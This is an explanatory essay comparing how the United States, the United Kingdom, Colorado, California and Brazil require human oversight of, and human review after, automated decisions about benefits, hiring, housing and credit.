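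An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also seek feedback from users and the public, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Unlike the Canadian directive, the memorandum has no scale of levels and never requires a person to make the final decision. If the disability benefit software in the earlier example scored 53% in Canada, an official would have to make the final decision in every case. In the United States, the software would need oversight "suitable" for its use, and the agency could decide that checking a sample of refusals was enough.

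The 2024 memorandum was stricter on this point, because it required agencies to identify the decisions that AI must not make without additional human oversight, and to provide a fail-safe where a person could not intervene immediately. M-25-21 keeps the fail-safe, where practicable, but requires only that oversight suit the use. A fail-safe limits the harm when something goes wrong. If the benefit software lost its connection to the income records, it could hold applications instead of refusing them. This protects people from a visible breakdown, but not from the mistakes of a system that is running normally.

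M-25-21 also keeps a form of review on request. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, without unnecessary burden. Yet OMB dropped the 2024 requirement to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. Other laws may require an agency to explain why it refused a benefit, but not necessarily what the software did. A claimant could therefore have a right to human review of the software's work without knowing that software was used, a difficulty Mobley also faced.

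OMB dropped two other protections that were in M-24-10. People could opt out of some AI-enabled decisions in favour of a human alternative, where practicable, and agencies had to look specifically for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. Losing the discrimination requirement may matter more for oversight, since individual appeals rarely reveal a pattern across groups. M-25-21 still requires agencies to monitor for adverse impacts, and a careful agency would include discrimination among them.

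Under both memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to want the system running. Canada sends waiver requests to a board outside the department, and that board has less at stake in any one project.

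Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to implement and document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must stop any use that does not comply unless they have waived the missing practice. As in Canada, the organisation that wants to use the software makes the first judgement about how dangerous it is. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but a high compliance rate in an inventory would mean little if the agency had classified few of its systems as high-impact.

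### Human judgment over the use of force

Neither M-25-21 nor its predecessor covers national security systems, and the US military has a separate rule for weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate, and the weapon could then select and attack targets by itself. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is department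 policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

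## From restriction to permission with safeguards: the United Kingdom's 2025 Act

Canada's directive bars software from making the final decision when a federal system's score is high enough. The United Kingdom also used to restrict automated decisions, by companies as well as government. Since February 2026, it has allowed most of them, provided the person affected can challenge the result.

The UK GDPR is the version of EU data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit. Its old Article 22, like the EU's, generally prohibited significant decisions about people made by software alone. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* lists the exceptions, which covered decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by domestic law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

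Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, describing this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but for most automated decisions it can now rely on its "legitimate interests", which means weighing its own reasons against the effect on the person. An employer that wants software to reject job applicants no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions and can instead argue that it receives more applications than its staff can read.

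### When the new rules apply

The new articles apply only if a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

The Act does not define "decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance it published on March 31, 2026 (ADM is automated decision-making), does not count software as making a decision when it merely applies a rule a person has already set. For example, a payment system that accepts only certain cards is carrying out the shop's choice. But a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then refuses a lease. Hiring software could do either. A form that turns away anyone without a driving licence is probably applying the employer's rule, while one that scores applicants' answers is evaluating them.

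A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as refusing a visa or imposing a fine, or a "similarly significant" effect. The second category is open-ended. The ICO includes automatic refusals of credit and automated recruitment, and says a frozen bank account can qualify but a recommended film usually does not. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that some of the new examples, including dynamic pricing, could bring more kinds of business under the rules. Because the same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another, the ICO advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell the two groups apart.

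The last test matters most for human oversight. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things like a person's health, reliability or performance at work. The ICO says it matters here because it is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge.

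### What makes involvement meaningful

Under the draft guidance, the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

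The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the other cases. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. A US federal agency might reasonably decide that checking a sample of benefit refusals was suitable oversight, but on the ICO's reading every refusal outside the sample would be solely automated.

All five criteria come under "should", which the ICO uses for good practice, rather than "must", which it uses for legal requirements (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The legal requirements are that human involvement be active rather than token and that it come before the organisation applies the decision. An employer could therefore argue that an untrained reviewer was still meaningfully involved, but it would have more trouble defending a reviewer who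 had no authority to disagree with the software.

Meaningful human involvement also has a disadvantage for the person affected, because it takes the decision outside the new articles. If a recruiter reads an applicant's file properly and then rejects them, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to a second review. That is sensible if the first review was good, but recruiters make mistakes of their own and can also repeat the software's.

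### The restrictions that remain

Article 22B keeps a version of the old restriction for special category data, which includes information about health, race and religion. If a significant decision uses any such data, software may not make it alone unless the organisation meets one of two conditions. The first is explicit consent covering all the personal data behind the decision, not just the special category data. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and in either case there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data.

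This restriction would cover only some of Derek Mobley's allegations, because race and health are special categories but age is not. A British employer whose software used applicants' medical histories would need to meet one of the conditions, but an employer whose software used only their dates of birth would not. Unjustified age discrimination would still be grounds for a separate claim under equality law.

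The other restriction, in Article 22B, stops an organisation from leaving a significant decision to software when it relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a new list of purposes that the law approves in advance as being in the public interest. An organisation relying on one of these purposes does not have to weigh the effect on the individual.

### What a person can do after the decision

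Article 22C requires four safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the information must be about the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. Someone refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it tells the person the outcome. An applicant in Mobley's position would then no longer need to infer from a timestamp that software had rejected him.

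The other three safeguards overlap, and the ICO accepts that people may use all of them in a single complaint. An applicant can make representations to add something the system missed, such as a qualification it misread. Human intervention means a person reviews the case and can change the result. The draft sets nearly the same standards for this reviewer as for someone involved from the start, and adds that the reviewer should have access to the original data and consider any new evidence. It also advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty.

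An organisation has one month to act on a request and can take two more if the request is complex, so an employer may fill the job before acting on the request.

UK law is clearer than South Korean law about who owes these duties. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the duties fall on the organisation that uses the output to make a decision about someone, regardless of who built the tool. An employer could not pass them to a software vendor like Workday. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

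### Police, intelligence services and ministers

Police and other law enforcement bodies follow separate rules that cover only decisions with adverse effects. They do not have to provide the four safeguards if doing so would, for example, prejudice an investigation or threaten national security, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. If software marked someone as a suspect and telling them would prejudice the investigation, an officer would have to review the case without being asked, whereas a rejected job applicant has to request a human review. However, the suspect may never learn about the review and can't correct a mistake in the file.

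The test is much weaker for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives humans no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision apparently falls outside the rule if an officer could have stepped in, even if none did.

Article 22D gives ministers wide powers over the general regime. By regulation, they can declare that certain cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, and that certain kinds of decision are or are not similarly significant. They can add safeguards or specify how an organisation must provide them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and ministers cannot use the power over safeguards to amend Article 22C.

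That protects the list of safeguards but not the range of decisions they apply to. If ministers declared that a recruiter's brief confirmation of a score counted as meaningful human involvement, the four safeguards would remain in the statute, but rejected applicants would lose all of them. Ministers could also use the power to make the ICO's five criteria legally binding.

### Red, amber and green applicants

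The ICO applied its reading of the law to recruitment in *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. According to Arnold & Porter, several did not know they were doing this, or did not acknowledge it. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't show how common the problem is. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator are presumably more careful than most, which suggests that the rest are no better.

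The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes software that sorts job applicants into green, amber and red. The hiring manager concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The manager gives real consideration to the successful candidate's scores and answers, but not to those of the red applicants, who most need a human check.

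An employer in this position can either properly review the applications marked red or let the software reject them and provide the safeguards. If 1,000 people apply and the software marks 700 of them red, reading those 700 applications at five minutes each would take about 58 hours. If the software rejects them and 5% ask for a review, a person has to read only 35 applications, which takes about three hours, and the other 665 applicants get no human review. Under the old law the second option was often unavailable. It is now legal and takes much less time, so more employers will probably choose it.

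The ICO also wants employers to treat all candidates at the same stage alike. If a manager happened to look at the files of a few candidates rated red and moved them forward, this would help those candidates but treat the others unequally.

### Draft guidance and an unwritten code

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The consultation closed on May 29, and Arnold & Porter expected a final version that summer, but the regulator's publication list, ICO's *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13, in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Companies meanwhile have an old version, written for an article that no longer exists, and a draft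 that the regulator may change.

The statutory code of practice has not appeared either. Regulations in force since May 12, 2026 require the regulator to write one, including a part on children's data, and Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant. It will also have to cover AI agents, on which the regulator collected evidence until November 20. An agent that books, buys and shares data for a user may make dozens of small choices before anyone sees a result. It isn't obvious which is the "decision" that a person should review.

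### The argument over the change

Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports the government's argument that the old rules were too complicated and discouraged useful automation, and that it could remove these hurdles while keeping the safeguards. Automation does have benefits, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) mentions faster and more consistent decisions, and criteria that an organisation can audit. The argument about simplicity is less convincing, because companies that used to ask whether an exception applied now have to ask whether a manager's involvement was meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges uncertainty about the scope of the rules and the safeguards, and evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

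Critics told Parliament in written evidence that the bill removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. Supporters can answer that the old right had wide exceptions, and that the safeguards now cover every significant automated decision, whatever its lawful basis. But unlike the old rule, which protected people without their having to act, most of the new one helps only those who object. The ICO warns that children, people with certain disabilities and people in financial difficulty may be less able to object.

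The same critics called the bill a missed opportunity to improve the safeguards, and objected to letting ministers redefine its central terms. Some peers, including the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, wanted the bill itself to define meaningful human involvement. The government's approach lets ministers respond to new technology without waiting for another Act. Parliament can reject the regulations they propose but cannot amend them, so it would have to accept or refuse a new definition whole. A short definition in the Act, with a power to add to it, would have kept most of the flexibility and given companies more certainty than a draft does.

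The Act also created a risk to trade. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* describes the new rules, together with looser limits on reusing data for AI, as the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the European Commission considers British protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, after Parliament had passed the Act, so it evidently did not think that removing the general restriction was enough to end equivalence. The renewal runs until December 2031, but the Commission can withdraw it sooner if protection weakens. It would have a reason to review the finding if ministers used Article 22D to count a recruiter's click as meaningful human involvement.

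## Human review after an adverse decision: Colorado and California

New rules on automated decisions will start to apply in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027. Like the United Kingdom's rules, they let companies use software to make decisions and give many of the people affected a way to challenge the result. In the United Kingdom, a company doesn't have to provide a second review if a person properly considered the case before the decision was made. California's rules work in much the same way. Colorado's are harder to satisfy. If a recruiter saw an applicant's score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision unless the employer shows that it didn't.

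### The 2024 act that Colorado never enforced

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. According to Byte Back (2026), the act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact. Someone who received an adverse decision could appeal it, and a human had to review the appeal if technically feasible. The right to appeal did not apply when an appeal would not be in the person's interest, for example because the delay could endanger their life.

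Legislators spent two years trying to amend the act (Mondaq, 2026) and postponed its start to June 30, 2026. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to block the act. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, and Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old law that summer. The repeal only takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act's duties may technically have applied in the second half of 2026, but companies had little reason to fear a penalty.

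### Which decisions the new law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. These decisions concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, and they can include decisions about price. For example, the law may apply to a landlord who demands twice the usual deposit, even without refusing the tenant, if the extra cost is likely to keep the tenant out.

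The software's output counts as a material influence only if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, such as by ranking or scoring people. For example, if a hospital rejects an unlicensed nurse and would have done so whatever the score, it could argue that the score did not affect the outcome.

The law excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. Canada's directive sensibly covers these tools, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's most relevant job could do as much damage as a low score. The law also excludes many fraud-prevention activities, including identity verification, so a tenant wrongly flagged by software as an impostor might have no right to a review.

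### What the rejected person gets

A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more information, including the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

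The usefulness of this explanation will depend on its detail. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* proposed that a deployer could not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" as the reason for a decision. In one example from the draft, a tenant had to pay a larger deposit because software predicted property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the tenant's risk score, 82 out of 100, and the rental history and credit score behind it.

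The person can then correct factual errors in the data, but the law does not require a company to correct opinions, predictions or scores. If software credited an applicant with three years of experience instead of eight, the applicant could have the number changed. To get the rejection itself changed, they would need the other right, "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

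- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

Colorado's criteria are in the statute, while the British regulator's similar criteria are mostly draft advice. The requirement to consider primary evidence is probably the most valuable, because a reviewer would have to look at the application itself and not just reread the software's assessment.

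This protection is weak because companies must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. An employer whose software rejects 50,000 applicants a year could argue that it cannot afford to grant every request for review. People would then have the least protection from the companies that automate the most. The attorney general's office has tried to limit this problem, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) covers factors for judging what is commercially reasonable.

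### Exemptions and enforcement

The law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Its main exemptions are by sector. Most health care providers and health insurers are exempt except when they act as employers, although Colorado has a separate statute on insurers' refusals of care. Hospitals that use software to decide who gets financial assistance must still tell patients how to request a human review, where one is available. The law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's existing rules on insurance algorithms. Medical devices under federal oversight are exempt, and schools can use their existing procedures for correcting records and hearing appeals.

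Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation only if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, and those that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period. The provision allowing it expires in January 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering seven areas of life, so the department will probably depend on complaints to find violations.

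People can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and the new law then divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. If Derek Mobley's case had arisen in Colorado, a software vendor could not have used its contract to pass its share of the liability to the employers. Mobley might also have found the 30-day explanation useful as evidence.

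### When a recruiter has seen the score

The attorney general had to write rules to implement the law, and the hardest question was how to tell whether software had influenced a human decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards in August. The revised draft of October 6 presumed that the software's output materially influenced the decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome.

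Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that a careful recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so companies would have little incentive to conduct human review. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) had also asked the state to give more weight to human involvement, and to accept that software that sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision.

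The attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, though they were not yet final in early December. The adopted text, quoted in Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, presumes a material influence if the software produces an output such as a rank, score or recommendation and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Agreement with the outcome no longer seems necessary. This answers Crenshaw's objection, though probably not as the Chamber wanted, because the presumption now also covers a recruiter who saw the score and disagreed with it.

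An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the decision went against the output also counts. In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

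This is a sensible way to deal with a recruiter who just clicks "reject". The state does not have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and the employer can best record what the recruiter read and for how long. The drawback is that even careful employers have to keep these records, for decisions that nobody may ever question.

The rules also require a company to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI "may not assist" with the review, which makes the reviewer more independent but slower if the file is long.

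The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged stronger rules in October. Business groups asked for more time, and the Chamber proposed that the duties start at least twelve months after the final rules.

### The argument over the narrower law

The sponsors argued that people mostly need to know why they lost a job or a home and have a chance to correct mistakes, and that the state could provide this without burdening companies too much. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senate President James Coleman called the new law "reasonable for businesses to comply with." The bill also had support outside business. The Colorado General Assembly committee record shows that the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition both testified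 for it. They may have preferred a modest law that would take effect to an ambitious one that legislators kept postponing.

The new law is also broader than the 2024 act in one respect, since it covers software with less influence over the decision. It specifies what a human reviewer must do, while the 2024 act only called for human review.

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law drops its duty of reasonable care and its impact assessments. Reviews of individual cases rarely reveal a pattern, such as lower scores for disabled applicants. Ordinary discrimination law still forbids this, but someone has to notice the pattern and prove it, usually without access to other applicants' files.

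The right to contest a decision is also weaker in one way. The old act required human review where "technically feasible", a condition that would have excused few companies because a human can nearly always read a file. The new condition, "commercially reasonable", lets a company object to the cost.

I think the critics have the better argument about discrimination, and the sponsors about individual mistakes. Legislators could have addressed both concerns by keeping a short duty to test for unequal results, which would have cost companies much less than the full 2024 program.

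### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), approved the state's rules on July 24, 2025, according to National Law Review's *What You Need to Know About California’s Finalized CCPA Amendments* (2025). The rules apply only to companies that the state's consumer privacy law covers. Zweifel-Keegan gives the thresholds as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

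The regulations cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that the company uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

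All three conditions are necessary. A trained recruiter with full authority fails the second if they never open the application, and a junior assistant who reads everything fails the third if they cannot overrule the score.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, which could have included a scoring tool used by a recruiter who read the score and then made a real choice. The final version does not cover that use, and the technology trade group CCIA (2026) contrasts California's threshold with Colorado's much lower one. California also does not cover insurance or government benefits, both of which Colorado covers.

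If the regulations apply, the company must notify people before it uses the software, and must explain on request how the software processed their information and how the company used the result. People can also opt out and have the company decide some other way, unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

California makes a large exception for hiring. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. So a Californian in Mobley's position might learn that software rejected him and still have no right to a human review. He could argue that the exception did not apply because the software discriminated, but he would need evidence of that to get the review.

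### A person before the decision or after it

Suppose a large apartment company receives 2,000 rental applications a year in each state, and its software recommends refusing 400 of them. If reading an application properly takes 15 minutes, reading all of them takes 500 hours. If the company lets the software decide and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review, it has to read 20 applications, which takes five hours.

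| | A person properly considers every application first | The software decides and a person reviews on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff time | 500 hours | 5 hours |
| California | The regulations do not apply | Notice and explanation duties apply, but the company need not offer an opt-out |
| Colorado | The law does not apply if the company can show that the software had no material influence | All duties apply, with review as far as commercially reasonable |

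In California, a company that spends the 500 hours to have staff read every application is fully exempt from the regulations. Reading only the 400 refusals would not be enough, because the regulations cover decisions to provide housing as well as decisions to deny it. A company whose staff already read every application is exempt without extra work. For most others, as for British employers, reviewing decisions on request takes far less work.

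Another problem with California's approach is that a company sends no notice if it believes its staff are properly involved. A refused tenant may therefore never learn that there was a score, let alone question whether anyone considered anything else.

In Colorado, the same 500 hours might not reduce the company's duties. If the staff saw the scores, the company would still have to provide the explanation and the second review for each refusal unless it had evidence of independent review. Crenshaw is right that this weakens the incentive to involve a person in the first decision, but it mostly removes the incentive to do so for show, since real review can still take the decision outside the law. A company could also have its staff decide before they see the software's output and use the software only to look for mistakes. That would avoid the presumption unless the output led staff to reopen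 the decision, and the company would learn how often its staff and software disagree.

The two states' rules differ most for employers. In California, an employer that qualifies for the hiring exception can decide without human involvement and doesn't have to provide human review afterward. In Colorado, the same employer must offer human review to rejected applicants who ask for it.

### Federal attempts to displace state laws

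President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and singled out Colorado's 2024 act for criticism. The department set up the task force in January 2026. The order puts pressure on states, but only a court ruling or an act of Congress can override a state statute.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the later proposals to override those laws.

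The xAI lawsuit is the more immediate threat to Colorado's law. Staney reports that enforcement is on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in the case. The court blocked enforcement in April, before SB 26-189 existed, so it is unclear how far the hold protects companies from the new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) said only that the lawsuit might delay the January start. The new law drops the old law's central anti-discrimination duty, so xAI may have to change its arguments.

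Companies would probably have some time to adjust even without the lawsuit. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" during that period. But that statement is not binding, and Attorney General Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, so a successor will decide how strictly to enforce the law.

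## Review without a guaranteed human, and a bill to change it: Brazil

Colorado and California specify what a human reviewer must be able to do. Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for a review of an automated decision, but a machine may carry it out. The 2018 version of the law required a human reviewer. In 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill that would restore human review for high-risk systems, but the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, has repeatedly put off its vote.

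### How the human reviewer disappeared

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Law (LGPD) originally let people request a review "by a natural person", meaning a human, of decisions made by software alone. Nazareno and Pinheiro, consultants to the Chamber, note that a provisional measure then removed those words. A provisional measure is a presidential decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. President Michel Temer issued this one on December 28, 2018, before the LGPD had taken effect, so nobody ever used the original right.

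Congress tried to bring back the human reviewer in 2019, when it turned the measure into a permanent law. Deputy Orlando Silva, as rapporteur, prepared the text for the vote. Congress added a third paragraph to Article 20 that required a natural person to conduct the review. The new data protection authority, the ANPD, would have written the detailed rules, taking into account an organisation's nature and size or how much data it processed.

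President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. The economy and science ministries, the comptroller general and the central bank had asked for the veto, according to the veto message from the Presidência da República (2019). The main reason, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) summarises it, was that human review might make many companies' business models unviable. The government was especially concerned about start-ups. It also argued that the requirement would disrupt credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit, which could affect inflation and monetary policy.

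The argument about start-ups is weak, because the vetoed paragraph required the ANPD to consider a company's size. In the government's defence, the ANPD was not yet operating, so a start-up could not have known how much relief it would get.

The consumer group Idec urged Congress to overturn several of that year's vetoes, but deputies and senators upheld this one on October 2, 2019. Serpro, the federal government's IT company, wrote in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* (2019) that another machine could now do the review.

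### What a machine can review

Article 20 still covers any decision software makes alone that affects a person's interests, including those that define their professional, consumer or credit profile. The company must explain its criteria on request, but it can withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

Article 20 does not specify what a review must involve or who must do it. Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman a loan because a database lists a debt she has already paid. If the bank corrects the record and runs the software again, she may get the loan, probably sooner than if she had waited for an employee to read her file. But if the software refused her because she had spent ten years abroad and had no Brazilian credit history, the same model would probably refuse her again on the same data. An employee or a modern language model could read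 a letter from her foreign bank, but Article 20 does not require the bank to accept the letter or to use a different system for the review.

A Brazilian in Derek Mobley's position could ask for a review under Article 20, which expressly mentions professional profiles. The employer could run the same screening software again and send a second rejection. It could also avoid Article 20 by having a recruiter approve the first rejection.

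In June 2024 a panel of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional cases, ruled on a ride-hailing platform's removal of a driver. The court treated the information behind the removal as personal data and held that drivers can demand the reasons and a review under Article 20. Platforms may still suspend a driver immediately for serious misconduct if they allow a defence afterwards. A chance to present a defence is more useful to a driver than having the same software run again, but the statute does not guarantee that a person will read the defence.

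The ANPD has been more tentative. It asked for public comments on automated decisions in late 2024. In 2026 it has also run a sandbox in which three companies test AI products under its supervision. TozziniFreire lists security, transparency and data governance as the topics for the sandbox's later stages, but not the review of decisions.

### Human review in the Senate's bill

Bill 2,338/2023 began as a draft by a commission of jurists, and the Senate passed its version on December 10, 2024. The text it sent to the Chamber of Deputies combines a right to contest decisions with operator control.

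Article 6 gives people affected by high-risk AI three rights: to have a decision, recommendation or prediction explained, to contest it and request a review, and to obtain human review of decisions. The third right is narrower than the second because it does not mention recommendations or predictions. If software ranks a job applicant last and a recruiter then rejects them, the applicant could clearly contest the ranking. But if they asked for human review, the employer might argue that a human had already made the only decision.

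Even so, the bill would cover more cases than the LGPD, because Article 6 is not limited to decisions that software makes alone. Article 14 lists high-risk uses, including hiring, promotion, dismissal, performance evaluation, judging eligibility for essential services, and assisting medical diagnosis where there is a significant risk to health. It excludes software that does not influence the result or only performs a narrow procedural task. An employer could not avoid the law just by having a recruiter approve the software's result, though it could claim that the recruiter had ignored the score. For systems outside the high-risk class, Article 5 gives people rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but any right to have a decision reviewed would still come from the LGPD.

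Under the bill, the right to human review depends on "the context, risk and state of the art of technological development". The reference to technology is odd, since better technology does not obviously make it easier or harder for a person to read a file. A company might argue that its model is too complex for a reviewer to check, or that a newer automated check is more accurate than a person. Accepting the second argument would defeat the purpose of a right to human review. The bill leaves it to regulators to decide details such as the deadline for the review and what the reviewer must read.

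Article 23 places a firmer duty on public bodies, which must give citizens an easy and effective way to obtain a human explanation and review of AI decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests. The competent official must provide the explanation and review. The duty also applies to companies that run public services.

Article 8 separately requires human supervision to prevent or reduce risks to people's rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse. Supervisors must be able to understand and interpret the system, make decisions about it and intervene in it, and they should give priority to irreversible effects. Article 18 also requires companies to document how far human supervision contributed to the system's results, which could help expose a reviewer who approved everything.

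A company that can show supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort may adopt effective alternative measures instead. Impossibility should be rare, since a company can nearly always assign someone to monitor a system, though that person may not be able to react in time if the software acts within milliseconds. "Disproportionate effort" is more useful to companies and resembles Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit on human review. Brazil's exception, however, covers only supervision of the system, not the right to review in Article 6. A lender that proved it could not supervise its software continuously would still have to respond to customers who objected to being refused a loan.

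The bill also avoids two problems with South Korea's Act. First, it counts anyone who uses AI in their own name or for their own benefit as a deployer, so an employer that buys screening software is clearly covered. A bank that builds a model for its own lending is a developer. Second, Article 11 lets people go to court individually or collectively, so a group of rejected applicants could assemble evidence that one applicant's file cannot provide.

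### What the Senate removed

The 2023 draft treated human involvement more strictly, as a comparison of its main provisions with the Senate's text shows.

| Matter | 2023 draft | Senate text, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can ask for human review | Anyone significantly affected by a decision, prediction or recommendation (Article 10) | People affected by decisions of high-risk systems (Article 6) |
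| Limit on human review | Not required if demonstrably impossible, but the company must still reconsider the decision | Depends on context, risk and the state of technology |
| Decisions that are hard to reverse or endanger life | A human must make the final determination (Article 11) | No such rule in the articles on rights and supervision |
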